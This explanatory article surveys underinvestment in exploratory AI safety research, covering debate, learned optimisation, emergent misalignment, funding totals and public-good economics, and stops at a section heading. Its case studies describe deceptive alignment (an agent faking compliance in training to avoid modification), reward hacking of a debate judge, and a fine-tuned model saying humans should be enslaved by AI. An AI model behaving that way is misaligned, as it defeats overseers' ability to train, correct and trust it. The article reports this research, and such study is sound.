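# Underinvestment in early-stage and exploratory AI safety research

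## What early-stage and exploratory AI safety research is

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious unintended harm. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field's technical work every year, includes methods for making systems follow instructions, for giving them acceptable values, and for getting useful work out of a system that may be trying to subvert its overseers. Broader definitions add governance, the study of how laws and institutions should handle advanced AI. Safety researchers work at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at universities, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and some work independently. Philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) pay for some of the research outside the companies.

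Much AI safety research effort goes into established agendas, which have agreed questions, methods and measures of progress. Many people in the field think the work done before an agenda exists gets less money and attention than it is worth. They usually mean rough ideas (methods nobody has yet tried under realistic conditions), new framings (ways of stating a problem that change which questions seem worth asking) and preliminary results (findings solid enough to report, but whose causes and limits nobody yet understands).

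Early-stage AI safety research is work whose question, method or result is not yet firm enough for a full paper or a scaled-up project. Exploratory research is work that people do to find out whether a direction is worth pursuing, rather than to advance one they already accept. A project can be one without being the other, because the terms describe different things, namely how firm the work is and its purpose.

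### A rough idea: debate

Training an AI system by rating its answers works only while the rater can tell good answers from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way past that limit. Two AI agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed number. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that claim holds, honesty is the best strategy for both agents, and the judge can get correct answers to questions far beyond their own ability.

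The support for this in 2018 was mostly an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Suppose a fast, error-free algorithm $H$ replaces the human. Alone, $H$ can answer only questions in the class P, those that can be solved quickly. If an agent can propose a solution $x$ for $H$ to check, they can together answer questions in NP. If a second agent can then raise any objection $y$, the question becomes whether some $x$ survives every $y$, written $\exists x \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, and each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

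For example, Alice and Bob might debate how many primes there are below a huge number. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the other two counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. They keep halving the range until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues also ran one toy experiment. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two players who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels to the network, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name the false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could change its answer along the way. A search algorithm chose which pixels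 the players revealed, so the experiment did not test whether training produces honest debaters.

The experiment also did not involve language or human judges. The researchers had built a website where people could argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, but they had only played this game informally, and they called debate a "proposal only for the natural language case". Later that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) described the first results as promising and asked whether the central claim would hold for statements that are hard to fact-check.

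The answers came slowly and are still mixed. In early tests, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) dates to 2022, people debated a reading-comprehension text, but this did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then trained one model as both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic that attacks the solution before a weaker AI judge. Without the critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and then held up. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. The gain depended on limiting the critic's word count, because the critic otherwise learned to win almost every debate by being long-winded.

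*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports that human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Initial accuracy was low partly by design, since about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Weaker AI models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. Eight years after debate was proposed, it has a literature and teams working on it, but its central claim is still in dispute for some of the judges who would have to rely on it.

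### A new framing: learned optimisation

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues ran no experiments for *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They pointed out that training is a search for a program that scores well, and that the program it finds might also run searches, guided by an objective of its own. They named such a program a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below"). They compared this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced people who want food, company and status, and who sometimes decide against having children.

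The framing splits one problem into two. Outer alignment means giving the training process an objective that matches what the programmers want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective rather than a stand-in. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Its behavior in training would be the same either way, so someone would have to test it in a maze with blue doors to find out which it learned.

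The most worrying version is deceptive alignment, in which a system with a different objective performs well in training because training would otherwise change that objective. Hubinger and colleagues give a worked example. An agent runs through a grid five times, and training can alter it only after the first two runs. Its programmers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it heads for B at once, training corrects it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. Deceptive alignment requires that the system have an objective that extends across training updates, have some model of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end.

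In 2019, nobody knew whether real systems would meet those conditions. *Risks from Learned Optimization* called its own analysis "still only speculative" and acknowledged that mesa-optimisers might turn out to be very unlikely, in which case inner alignment would not be a concern. Its contribution was an argument that the problem could arise and a vocabulary for discussing it.

The vocabulary spread. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) already listed preventing risks from learned optimisation among the field's lines of work. Arb Research's review uses the concepts to distinguish between approaches: the everyday method of correcting a model's outputs assumes that there are no mesa-optimisers, while some researchers who study models' internal states hope to catch deceptive alignment there even when behaviour looks safe. A framing can shape research in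 this way without being confirmed, since people can organise their work around a hypothesis for years before anyone learns whether it is true.

### A preliminary result: emergent misalignment

In 2025 a group led by Jan Betley fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When asked for philosophical thoughts, one such chatbot replied that "humans should be enslaved by AI", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the reported rate of such answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and notes a replication on an openly available model.

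As a control, the group also presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Bad code alone therefore did not cause the misbehaviour, but there was no accepted explanation of what did. The evidence also covered only one way of producing the misbehaviour, which was fine-tuning on text from a model instructed to answer badly.

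Within months, in June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported producing the effect with bad advice in eight further subjects, from health to car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They also produced it with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. They traced the effect to directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to villainous characters. Strengthening one of these directions made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model misbehave less. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the damage from the insecure code.

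Some of their findings narrow the result. Rewarding a model for cheating on real coding tasks led to more deception but no broad misalignment, and human-written text caused broad misalignment only under limited conditions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that fine-tuning on human-written documents about villains does not reliably trigger it, though synthetic question-and-answer pairs made from the same documents do. It is therefore unclear how much the phenomenon matters for ordinary training. It has still become a research agenda, and the original study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, which Pulzo covered in *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*.

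### What early-stage work is not

Basic research aims at understanding without a particular use in view, and it can be thoroughly established. Efforts to reverse-engineer neural networks, for example, have known methods and large teams. Debate, by contrast, was a practical proposal for training AI systems from the start, but it was at a very early stage.

Early-stage work can be experimental, and not all theory is early-stage. Emergent misalignment was an experimental finding from the start, while a new theorem about a debate protocol that others have studied for years may be a routine advance. People nonetheless tend to equate early-stage work with theory, perhaps because the two have often been published in the same place. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, while applied work went to a preprint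 server.

Whether research is early-stage doesn't depend on how many people work on it. Many researchers studied emergent misalignment while its cause was still unclear, so it was both popular and early-stage. An approach that most researchers have dropped after a fair trial is unpopular but not early-stage.

Whether research is early-stage depends on how developed the idea is, whatever the researcher's experience. Two of the three people who proposed debate had already published influential work on learning from human preferences, while a student's first project may be a careful replication inside an established agenda. Newcomers with unproven ideas are at a double disadvantage because neither they nor their ideas have a track record, but a policy of funding newcomers will not necessarily fund new ideas.

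Some projects are harder to classify. A company that spends months of computing time on an untried training method, to learn whether it deserves further work, is doing exploratory research, because the definition does not depend on cost. The debate training at Google DeepMind is a borderline case. Kenton and colleagues asked whether the method was feasible at all under realistic conditions, but they did so within an agenda that already had an eight-year history and established measures of success.

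A polished paper in a neglected area is usually not early-stage, even if few people read it, but it can still be exploratory. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) is a formal study written when there was little direct work on debate to cite beyond the original proposal and one image-classification demonstration. Its mathematics may have been complete, but the study was examining whether there was good reason to believe the idea. Work can also be early-stage but hardly exploratory, such as a two-day test of a small change to a standard method. The result is not firm, but everyone involved already accepts the direction.

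These judgements are harder in a field that has not settled on a common approach, because one group may consider an agenda established while another considers it unproven. Kirchner and colleagues report that some researchers consider alignment research "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it still lacks a shared framework of the kind Thomas Kuhn described. They suggest that the field's exploratory character may be a strength.

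### From private note to funded programme

A typical idea starts as a note that its author shares with a few colleagues. It may then become a forum post, a pilot (a small test of whether the idea works at all), a paper, and finally a programme with staff and a budget, though plenty of work skips steps or takes them in another order. In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues described the early stages, in which researchers exchanged ideas through semi-public manuscripts, talks and instant messages as well as in print. Their dataset held 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints on alignment.

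An idea can stall between any two of these stages. A note may never leave its author's circle, in which case no dataset records it. A post may need an engineer its author doesn't have; Arb Research lists AE Studio among the few names attached to finding overlooked ideas and building prototypes with theorists who could use that help. The obstacle between pilot and paper may be technical. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that dialogue systems were still far from human performance, so money alone could not have made a full test of debate between AI systems possible, although the human-only experiments they proposed needed mainly people and time. Learned optimisation did not even have an obvious pilot to run, because there was no formal specification of optimisation to test a network against and tools for inspecting networks were weak.

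Emergent misalignment met few of these obstacles. The dataset was small, a few dozen questions were enough to reveal the effect, and other groups could reproduce it. The problem was also legible, meaning an outsider such as a funder or reviewer could easily understand it and judge whether work on it was good. Arb Research acknowledges that its review, despite trying to include early-stage work, mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". The examples of debate, learned optimisation and emergent misalignment share this bias. All three were published and led to further work, so they cannot show how often rough ideas succeed.

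Someone has to provide money or working time at every step, and three terms from economics describe who benefits. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people cannot easily be stopped from using. The debate protocol has been one since its publication. A spillover is the part of a project's benefit that goes to people who neither funded it nor worked on it. Google DeepMind's experiments drew on an idea that researchers at OpenAI had worked out, and Betley's group adapted its insecure code from a dataset that Evan Hubinger and others had made in 2024. Appropriability is how much of a project's benefit the people who fund it or do the work can capture, as profit, credit or position. Betley's group could not charge anyone for using the discovery of emergent misalignment, but its members could claim credit for it by publishing a paper in *Nature*.

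## What "too little" means, and what the figures show

People who say that early-stage AI safety research gets too little funding can mean at least three things: that society spends too little on AI safety as a whole, that exploratory work gets too small a share of what the field spends, or that good exploratory proposals go unfunded.

"Too little" can mean that the whole field is underfunded, that exploratory work gets too small a share of the money, or that good exploratory proposals are turned down. Any of these can be true without the others. A badly underfunded field might still divide its money sensibly between new ideas and established agendas, and a well-funded one might put almost everything into established agendas. Funders might also give exploratory work a reasonable share but choose worse proposals over good ones.

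These claims also need different evidence. Underinvestment means that one more dollar of spending would bring society more than a dollar of benefit. Showing that the total is too small therefore requires an estimate of what another dollar of safety work would achieve and what that is worth. To show that the exploratory share is too small, someone would have to sort spending by how developed each idea was when it was funded, and then show that moving a dollar from established to exploratory work would do more good. For unfunded proposals, the evidence would be funders' records of what they rejected and why, ideally with follow-up on what happened to the projects.

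### Jones's model of total spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses cost-benefit analysis to estimate what the United States should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies assign to preventing one death when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head (about $85,000). If AI poses a 1% risk over the next decade or two, spending several percent of GDP a year to remove it could be reasonable, provided the spending works.

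In the model, a typical person has income $y$, spends $x$ of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, $c = y - x$. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability $\delta(x)$. Otherwise they go on to a future life worth $V$. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V,$$

where $u(c)$ is the satisfaction they get from consumption and $\beta$ discounts the future. They should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much in lost consumption as it gains them in expected survival. If $s$ is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, that condition becomes

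$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times \tilde{V}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by one percent, $\delta$ is the risk, and $\tilde{V}$ is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%, so it could be worth spending almost 2% of GDP.

For his full calculation, Jones needs to say how the risk falls as spending rises. He assumes that it starts at 1%, that no amount of money could remove more than half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. With these inputs the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This places no value on future generations. Jones then changed one input at a time:

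| Change from the baseline | Best spending per year (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk starts at 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2 |
| Future people, equal in number to today's population, also count | 29.5 |

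He also ran 10 million simulations that drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, with the starting risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%.

The zeros are cases where even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of benefit. Jones approximates the return on that first dollar as the product of three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5), the number of years (10), and the fraction of a year's GDP that people would pay to remove all of that risk (0.6). The product is 3, so the first dollar brings about three dollars of benefit at the baseline. If the starting risk were 0.1%, it would bring only 30 cents. By the same approximation, with the other inputs unchanged, safety spending is not worthwhile if the starting risk is below about a third of a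 percent.

### What funders and companies spend

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones said he couldn't give the exact right number, but that it was far higher than current spending.

Spending is rising fast. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. By comparison, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book, *The Precipice*, put that year's spending on reducing AI risk at $10 million to $50 million.

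The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's grantmakers, lists eleven. Its figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many of these figures are guesses from public information. For example, the 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy comes from doubling the growth in its reported total over the first half of the year. The totals also count some money twice because funders give to one another.

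Even $1.8 billion is about 170 times less than 1% of US GDP, and about 1,400 times less than Jones's average of 8.1%. Some published comparisons show a wider gap because they use older figures. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts global spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed that year. It concludes that the US alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more than that estimate.

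These totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could be more than all the philanthropy combined. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at the large AI company with the highest share, and less than 1% at the one with the lowest. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* put all AI investment at about 1% of US GDP. Spending 5% of that on safety would come to about $15 billion a year. This is a rough upper guess, since a team's share of staff can differ a lot from its share of computing costs, and AI investment has grown since. It would still be about a twentieth of the 1% of GDP that Jones considers justified in most of his scenarios.

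### Objections to Jones's inputs

Jones's 1% risk is a guess, but he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists reasons to distrust such answers, including overconfidence and the effect of wording. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who complained that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". However, Jones's baseline is well below the survey's median. If Jones's other inputs are right, some spending is justified unless the 5% estimate is at least about 15 times too high.

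Jones also assumes that human extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts his conclusion that society should invest significantly, but she doubts that governments value extinction this way. She looks at asteroid defence, where the danger also threatens everyone and no country can keep the benefit to itself. By her rough calculation, US spending on it implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life. Jones uses $7.5 million, because the people in his calculation will be ten years older when the danger comes. With Chevalier's figure and Jones's other baseline inputs, the first dollar of safety spending would bring about 30 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

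Chevalier's comparison doesn't show that Jones is wrong, because governments may be spending too little on asteroids as well. It is better evidence of how much governments will spend than of how much they should. Chevalier suggests that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge, and notes that 60% of Americans in a 2023 poll thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority.

She has a similar objection to Jones's comparison with Covid-19, when the US gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. People who stayed at home were mostly protecting themselves, so their sacrifice is weak evidence of what they would give up to protect the whole world. Jones himself says there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount.

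A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post made a different objection. Charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends can save a life for around $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. That is a good reason for a donor to consider global health first, but by the economic definition, both global health and AI safety could be underfunded.

The least certain inputs concern what the money would achieve. Jones has no data on how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and it is hard to imagine what a research field would do with that much money. Lashkari asks what the investment would consist of, and points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development, adding costs that the model omits. He also questions whether a single best-guess probability is the right basis for the decision. A cautious planner might consider a range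 of plausible probabilities and choose the action that does best under the worst of them. The model also assumes that people decide once, although they will learn more about the danger as AI develops.

Nobody has measured what the next billion dollars of AI safety spending would achieve, which is the relevant number at today's scale. The model uses a smooth curve on which the earliest dollars are the most productive. That might be wrong in either direction for a young field, because early money may go to obvious projects or to training people who only become productive later. The claim that society spends too little on AI safety is therefore plausible and holds under large changes to most of Jones's inputs, but it depends on safety spending being at least moderately effective.

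Jones's model also treats safety spending as a single total, so even a perfect estimate of the right total would not show how to divide it between exploratory and other research. Exploratory research would matter in the model mainly by increasing the share of the risk that spending can remove, but Jones holds that share fixed.

### The exploratory share

No published count appears to separate exploratory from established AI safety work by money, staff or number of projects. Recent reviews sort the field by subject instead.

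For its 2025 review, Arb Research went through every alignment preprint it could find, every Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter, and sorted about 800 links by research approach. It estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, the everyday correction of models' outputs, compared with 10 to 50 on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. These headcounts don't show which work is exploratory. A company's training team may be trying something new in iterative alignment, and unlearning already has evaluation methods and published critiques of them.

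The review is also biased towards legible work. Arb Research used only public information, left out private documents and chat servers, and spent about two hours on each entry. Any share of exploratory work calculated from its list would probably be too low, and the size of the error can't be estimated from the list.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers which technical research on AI reliability and security should get money. It divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Only 53 did so, between December 2024 and March 2025, rating about five areas each. They used five-point scales to show how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The first, measuring importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or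 $10 billion in damage. The second, measuring tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". The survey multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a score out of 25.

The study of how abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with 21.25. The next four areas were tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22), tests for deception and related behaviour (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70) and tests of hacking ability (19.13). Six of the top ten areas were about improving tests for dangerous abilities, and practical work generally ranked higher than theory.

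The exact order means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area. All three gave it a 5, and if one had given it a 4, the area would have dropped to third place. The group left out areas with two or fewer ratings on either question, so the least familiar directions were the most likely to be excluded.

The design also made it hard for exploratory research to score well. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written key publications in each area, so a direction with no publications would have had nobody to represent it. The tractability question asked about measurable progress within two years, but early-stage work often has no agreed measure of progress. They acknowledge that their definition disadvantages longer-term research. They also list eight areas that respondents considered important but too hard to advance with $10 million in two years,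 including work on getting models to reveal what they know. Some of that work may be exploratory, but the other areas are security engineering, which needs large budgets more than new ideas.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 named at least one direction that they rated 4 or higher on both questions. This suggests that researchers see useful ways to spend more money in total, although they were mostly rating their own fields.

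The think tank Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to scan the field for neglected projects. His scan covers 34 areas and 77 organisations, but he narrowed it to advocacy about extinction risk and to making advanced AI go well for animals. He left out technical research because he thought it was much better funded than policy work and because other grantmakers were already looking for neglected research ideas. He said some technical subfields might be underfunded, but that he was not in a good position to tell which. If he is right about advocacy, AI safety as a whole could need more money even if research is not the best place to put it.

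Grant sizes give a rough hint about the exploratory share. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving's 226 public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, while the 234 grants made through Manifund, a platform where individuals choose projects to fund, averaged about $26,000. Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and BlueDot Impact all make small grants to individuals or new projects. Together they give about $13 million a year on the bulletin's latest figures, less than 1% of its forecast for giving by all funders in 2026.

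That is a small share, but early-stage work is cheap, so small grants could make up less than 1% of the money even if every good pilot got funded. A newcomer's grant may pay for routine work, while a large grant to an established organisation may pay for someone to try a strange idea. To measure the exploratory share properly, someone would have to read grant descriptions and classify each project by how firm its question and method were when it was funded. Comparing returns would then take years of follow-up.

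### Proposals that nobody funded

Acceptance rates could help show whether funding is too low, but safety funders publish little about the applications they reject. One of the few published numbers is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has had a fund of more than $10 million since late 2023, and it chose its latest projects from over 100 proposals. That total doesn't separate exploratory proposals from the rest or show how many of the rejected ones were good.

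For most other funders, the bulletin gives only the number of grants, such as 89 in 2025 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and 27 for Schmidt Sciences. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has specialised in small grants to individuals, hasn't published a payout report in a long time. Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research, so its acceptance rate would leave out most of the people it might have funded, including those it never contacted.

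Even complete acceptance rates would be hard to interpret. A fund that accepts 5% of applications may be rejecting excellent projects or receiving a lot of poor ones, while one that accepts half may have put off most people with unusual ideas before they applied. Comparing projects just above and just below a funder's cut-off would give better evidence, because the funder judged their proposals to be of similar quality. If the rejected projects that went ahead anyway did about as well as the funded ones, the cut-off was probably too strict. No AI safety funder appears to have published such a comparison, or even a set of exploratory proposals that it narrowly rejected.

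Funders give differing accounts of unmet need. When EA Funds, which manages several charitable funds, launched its Transformative AI Fund, it said that this niche "needs many more funders, evaluators, and organizations". That may be true, but EA Funds gave no figures and had an obvious reason to say so when launching a fund. Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious new safety initiatives, which suggests that, at least for large projects, it is short of projects to fund rather than money.

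People often argue instead from examples, saying that funders should back more cheap ideas because one that few people took seriously became an important research direction. This argument is prone to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that are still visible. Suppose a funder pays for 100 pilots at $50,000 each, and one of them leads to something worth $2 million. Anyone who looks only at that pilot sees a fortyfold return, but the programme cost $5 million and brought back 40 cents on the dollar. If the successful pilot had been worth $20 million, the programme would have returned four dollars for every dollar spent, but the success story would sound much the same.

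Some failures become public. Arb Research's list of directions that did not work out includes a Google DeepMind report of negative results with sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable patterns inside a neural network. The team then made that research a lower priority. But this was a well-known method at a large company. A student who spends two months on an idea and drops it may not publish a report.

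Successes as well as failures could be missing from the records. A good idea that no one funded may never become visible, and an idea that influenced later work through a private conversation may get no credit. Survivorship bias makes the average return on funded pilots look too high, and the value of the pilots that funders turned down is unknown. To estimate either, a funder would have to list every exploratory proposal it received, funded or rejected, and check several years later what had come of each.

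## Safety knowledge as a public good

One economic reason to expect too little AI safety research is that the knowledge it produces is a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper led by researchers at Oxford, set out a version of this argument. In steps, it runs:

1. Any number of people can use safety knowledge without using it up.
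2. It is hard to stop people from using it, whether or not they paid for it.
3. Whoever decides whether to pay for research counts only the benefit to themselves.
4. Research therefore gets less money than everyone who benefits would, between them, want it to have.

People can use a public good without using it up, and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, the economist Paul Samuelson introduced the first idea to modern economics in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added the second in 1959. Scientific ideas are one of the encyclopedia's examples.

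### Samuelson's condition and a $100,000 pilot

A person buying bread should stop when one more loaf is worth no more to them than it costs. Samuelson worked out the matching rule for a good that everyone uses at once. One more unit benefits everybody, so society should keep adding units until the extra benefits to all users, added together, equal the extra cost. If $G$ units of research are worth $b_i(G)$ to organisation $i$ and cost $C(G)$, the condition is

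$$\sum_i b_i'(G) = C'(G),$$

where the dash marks the effect of one more unit. As *Pure and Impure Public Goods* points out, the rule covers bread too, because nobody else puts any value on your loaf and the sum contains only your own benefit.

Suppose a pilot study costs $100,000 and would be worth $40,000 to each of ten organisations. The total benefit is $400,000, four times the cost. But an organisation that paid for it alone would lose $60,000, so none does. If all ten split the bill, each would pay $10,000 and come out $30,000 ahead. Each would do better still if the other nine paid, because it would get $40,000 worth of results for free.

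Three organisations would be enough to cover the cost, since each could pay about $33,300 and still gain about $6,700. A small group might do this if its members could find one another and agree. But each of the ten would prefer that three others paid, and if its share of the cost depends on how much it wants the results, it has a reason to understate its interest.

Samuelson's condition also shows how many pilots to fund. Suppose that a second pilot on the same question would be worth $30,000 to each organisation, a third $20,000, a fourth $10,000 and a fifth $5,000. The fourth would be worth $100,000 in total, which just covers its cost, so society should fund four. The organisations acting separately would fund none. If one of them were large enough to gain $120,000 from the first pilot and $90,000 from the second, it would fund only the first. The argument therefore implies that there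 will be too little safety research, but not necessarily none.

### Keeping knowledge from others

Using knowledge doesn't deplete it, but producing it takes scarce resources. Blomquist and colleagues note that computing power, funding and specialised talent are all limited, and that their owners can withhold them. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered a joint international project for safety research, but worried that it might not be worth taking safety researchers away from the leading AI companies. Such limits restrict how much research gets done, but don't make the results harder to share.

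Safety knowledge is easier to withhold than the public-good argument assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether people can be excluded from a good depends on technology, law and custom as well as on the good itself. An AI company can decide not to publish a finding, which is especially easy with early-stage work that may exist only in an internal note and a few people's heads. Several companies could also share results only among themselves, which would make the knowledge a club good, something all members can use but outsiders can't, like a film in a cinema.

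Some knowledge is also tied to one company's models. Discoveries about the inner workings of a proprietary model are of limited use to people who can't examine it, and outsiders can't easily make such discoveries. Ho and colleagues named access to models as a main obstacle for their joint project. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, proposes requiring the leading companies to release small "analog" versions of their models, so that independent researchers can develop safety methods that carry over to the originals. It estimates that this would take a company one extra distillation run, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The benefit depends on how well findings from the small model hold for the large one.

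Secrecy weakens the argument less than it might seem to. A company that can keep a safety method to itself has more reason to pay for developing it, but other companies then have to rediscover the method or do without it, even though sharing it would cost almost nothing. Even a secret method can protect people who never paid for it. If a company uses one to stop its model from helping someone build a biological weapon, the potential victims benefit without knowing the method exists. Secrecy may also be temporary. Blomquist and colleagues expect advances in safety techniques to influence the whole field eventually, partly because AI researchers have usually shared papers and code openly.

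### Whose benefits the payers count

A reasonable first guess is that companies count only their own benefit when they fund safety research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many of AI's potential harms would fall on people other than the developer, which may leave companies with too little reason to fund research that reduces them. A developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

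This case rests mainly on theory, and the theoretical results are mixed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that there were no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to several firms, which compete to sell products built on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because the firms don't pay it for the full benefit. However, competition generally pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Tsoy's model covers product safety, not research findings, which competitors could copy.

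Philanthropic funders are a bigger problem for the argument. A funder that counts benefits to everyone would pay for the pilot, because its $400,000 of benefits exceed its $100,000 cost. If such a funder had enough money and knew about every worthwhile pilot, there would be no underinvestment of this kind. AI safety has several large philanthropic funders, including Coefficient Giving.

But even an entirely impartial funder has a limited budget. Philanthropic giving to AI safety is still tiny compared with Jones's estimates of what the United States alone should spend. If those estimates are even roughly right, funders will have to leave many good projects without money. In that case, the free riders are the governments, companies and members of the public who benefit from the research without paying for it, not the funders.

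Impartial funders can still free-ride on one another. Two might both want the pilot to happen, but each would prefer the other to pay so that it can spend its own $100,000 on something else. The likely harm is a delay, or no pilot at all if each assumes the other has paid. This problem is milder than the one facing the ten organisations, because either funder would rather pay than lose the pilot.

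Real donors also have mixed motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by the economist James Andreoni, who found that American charitable giving doesn't fit a model in which donors care only about the good their money does. Studies of US public radio found that each extra dollar of government money reduced private donations by only 12 to 19 cents. In a field experiment, listeners pledged more when they heard about another donor's large gift. A handful of foundations with professional staff may behave differently, and nobody appears to have measured how AI safety funders respond to one another's grants.

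### Free-riding in experiments and between states

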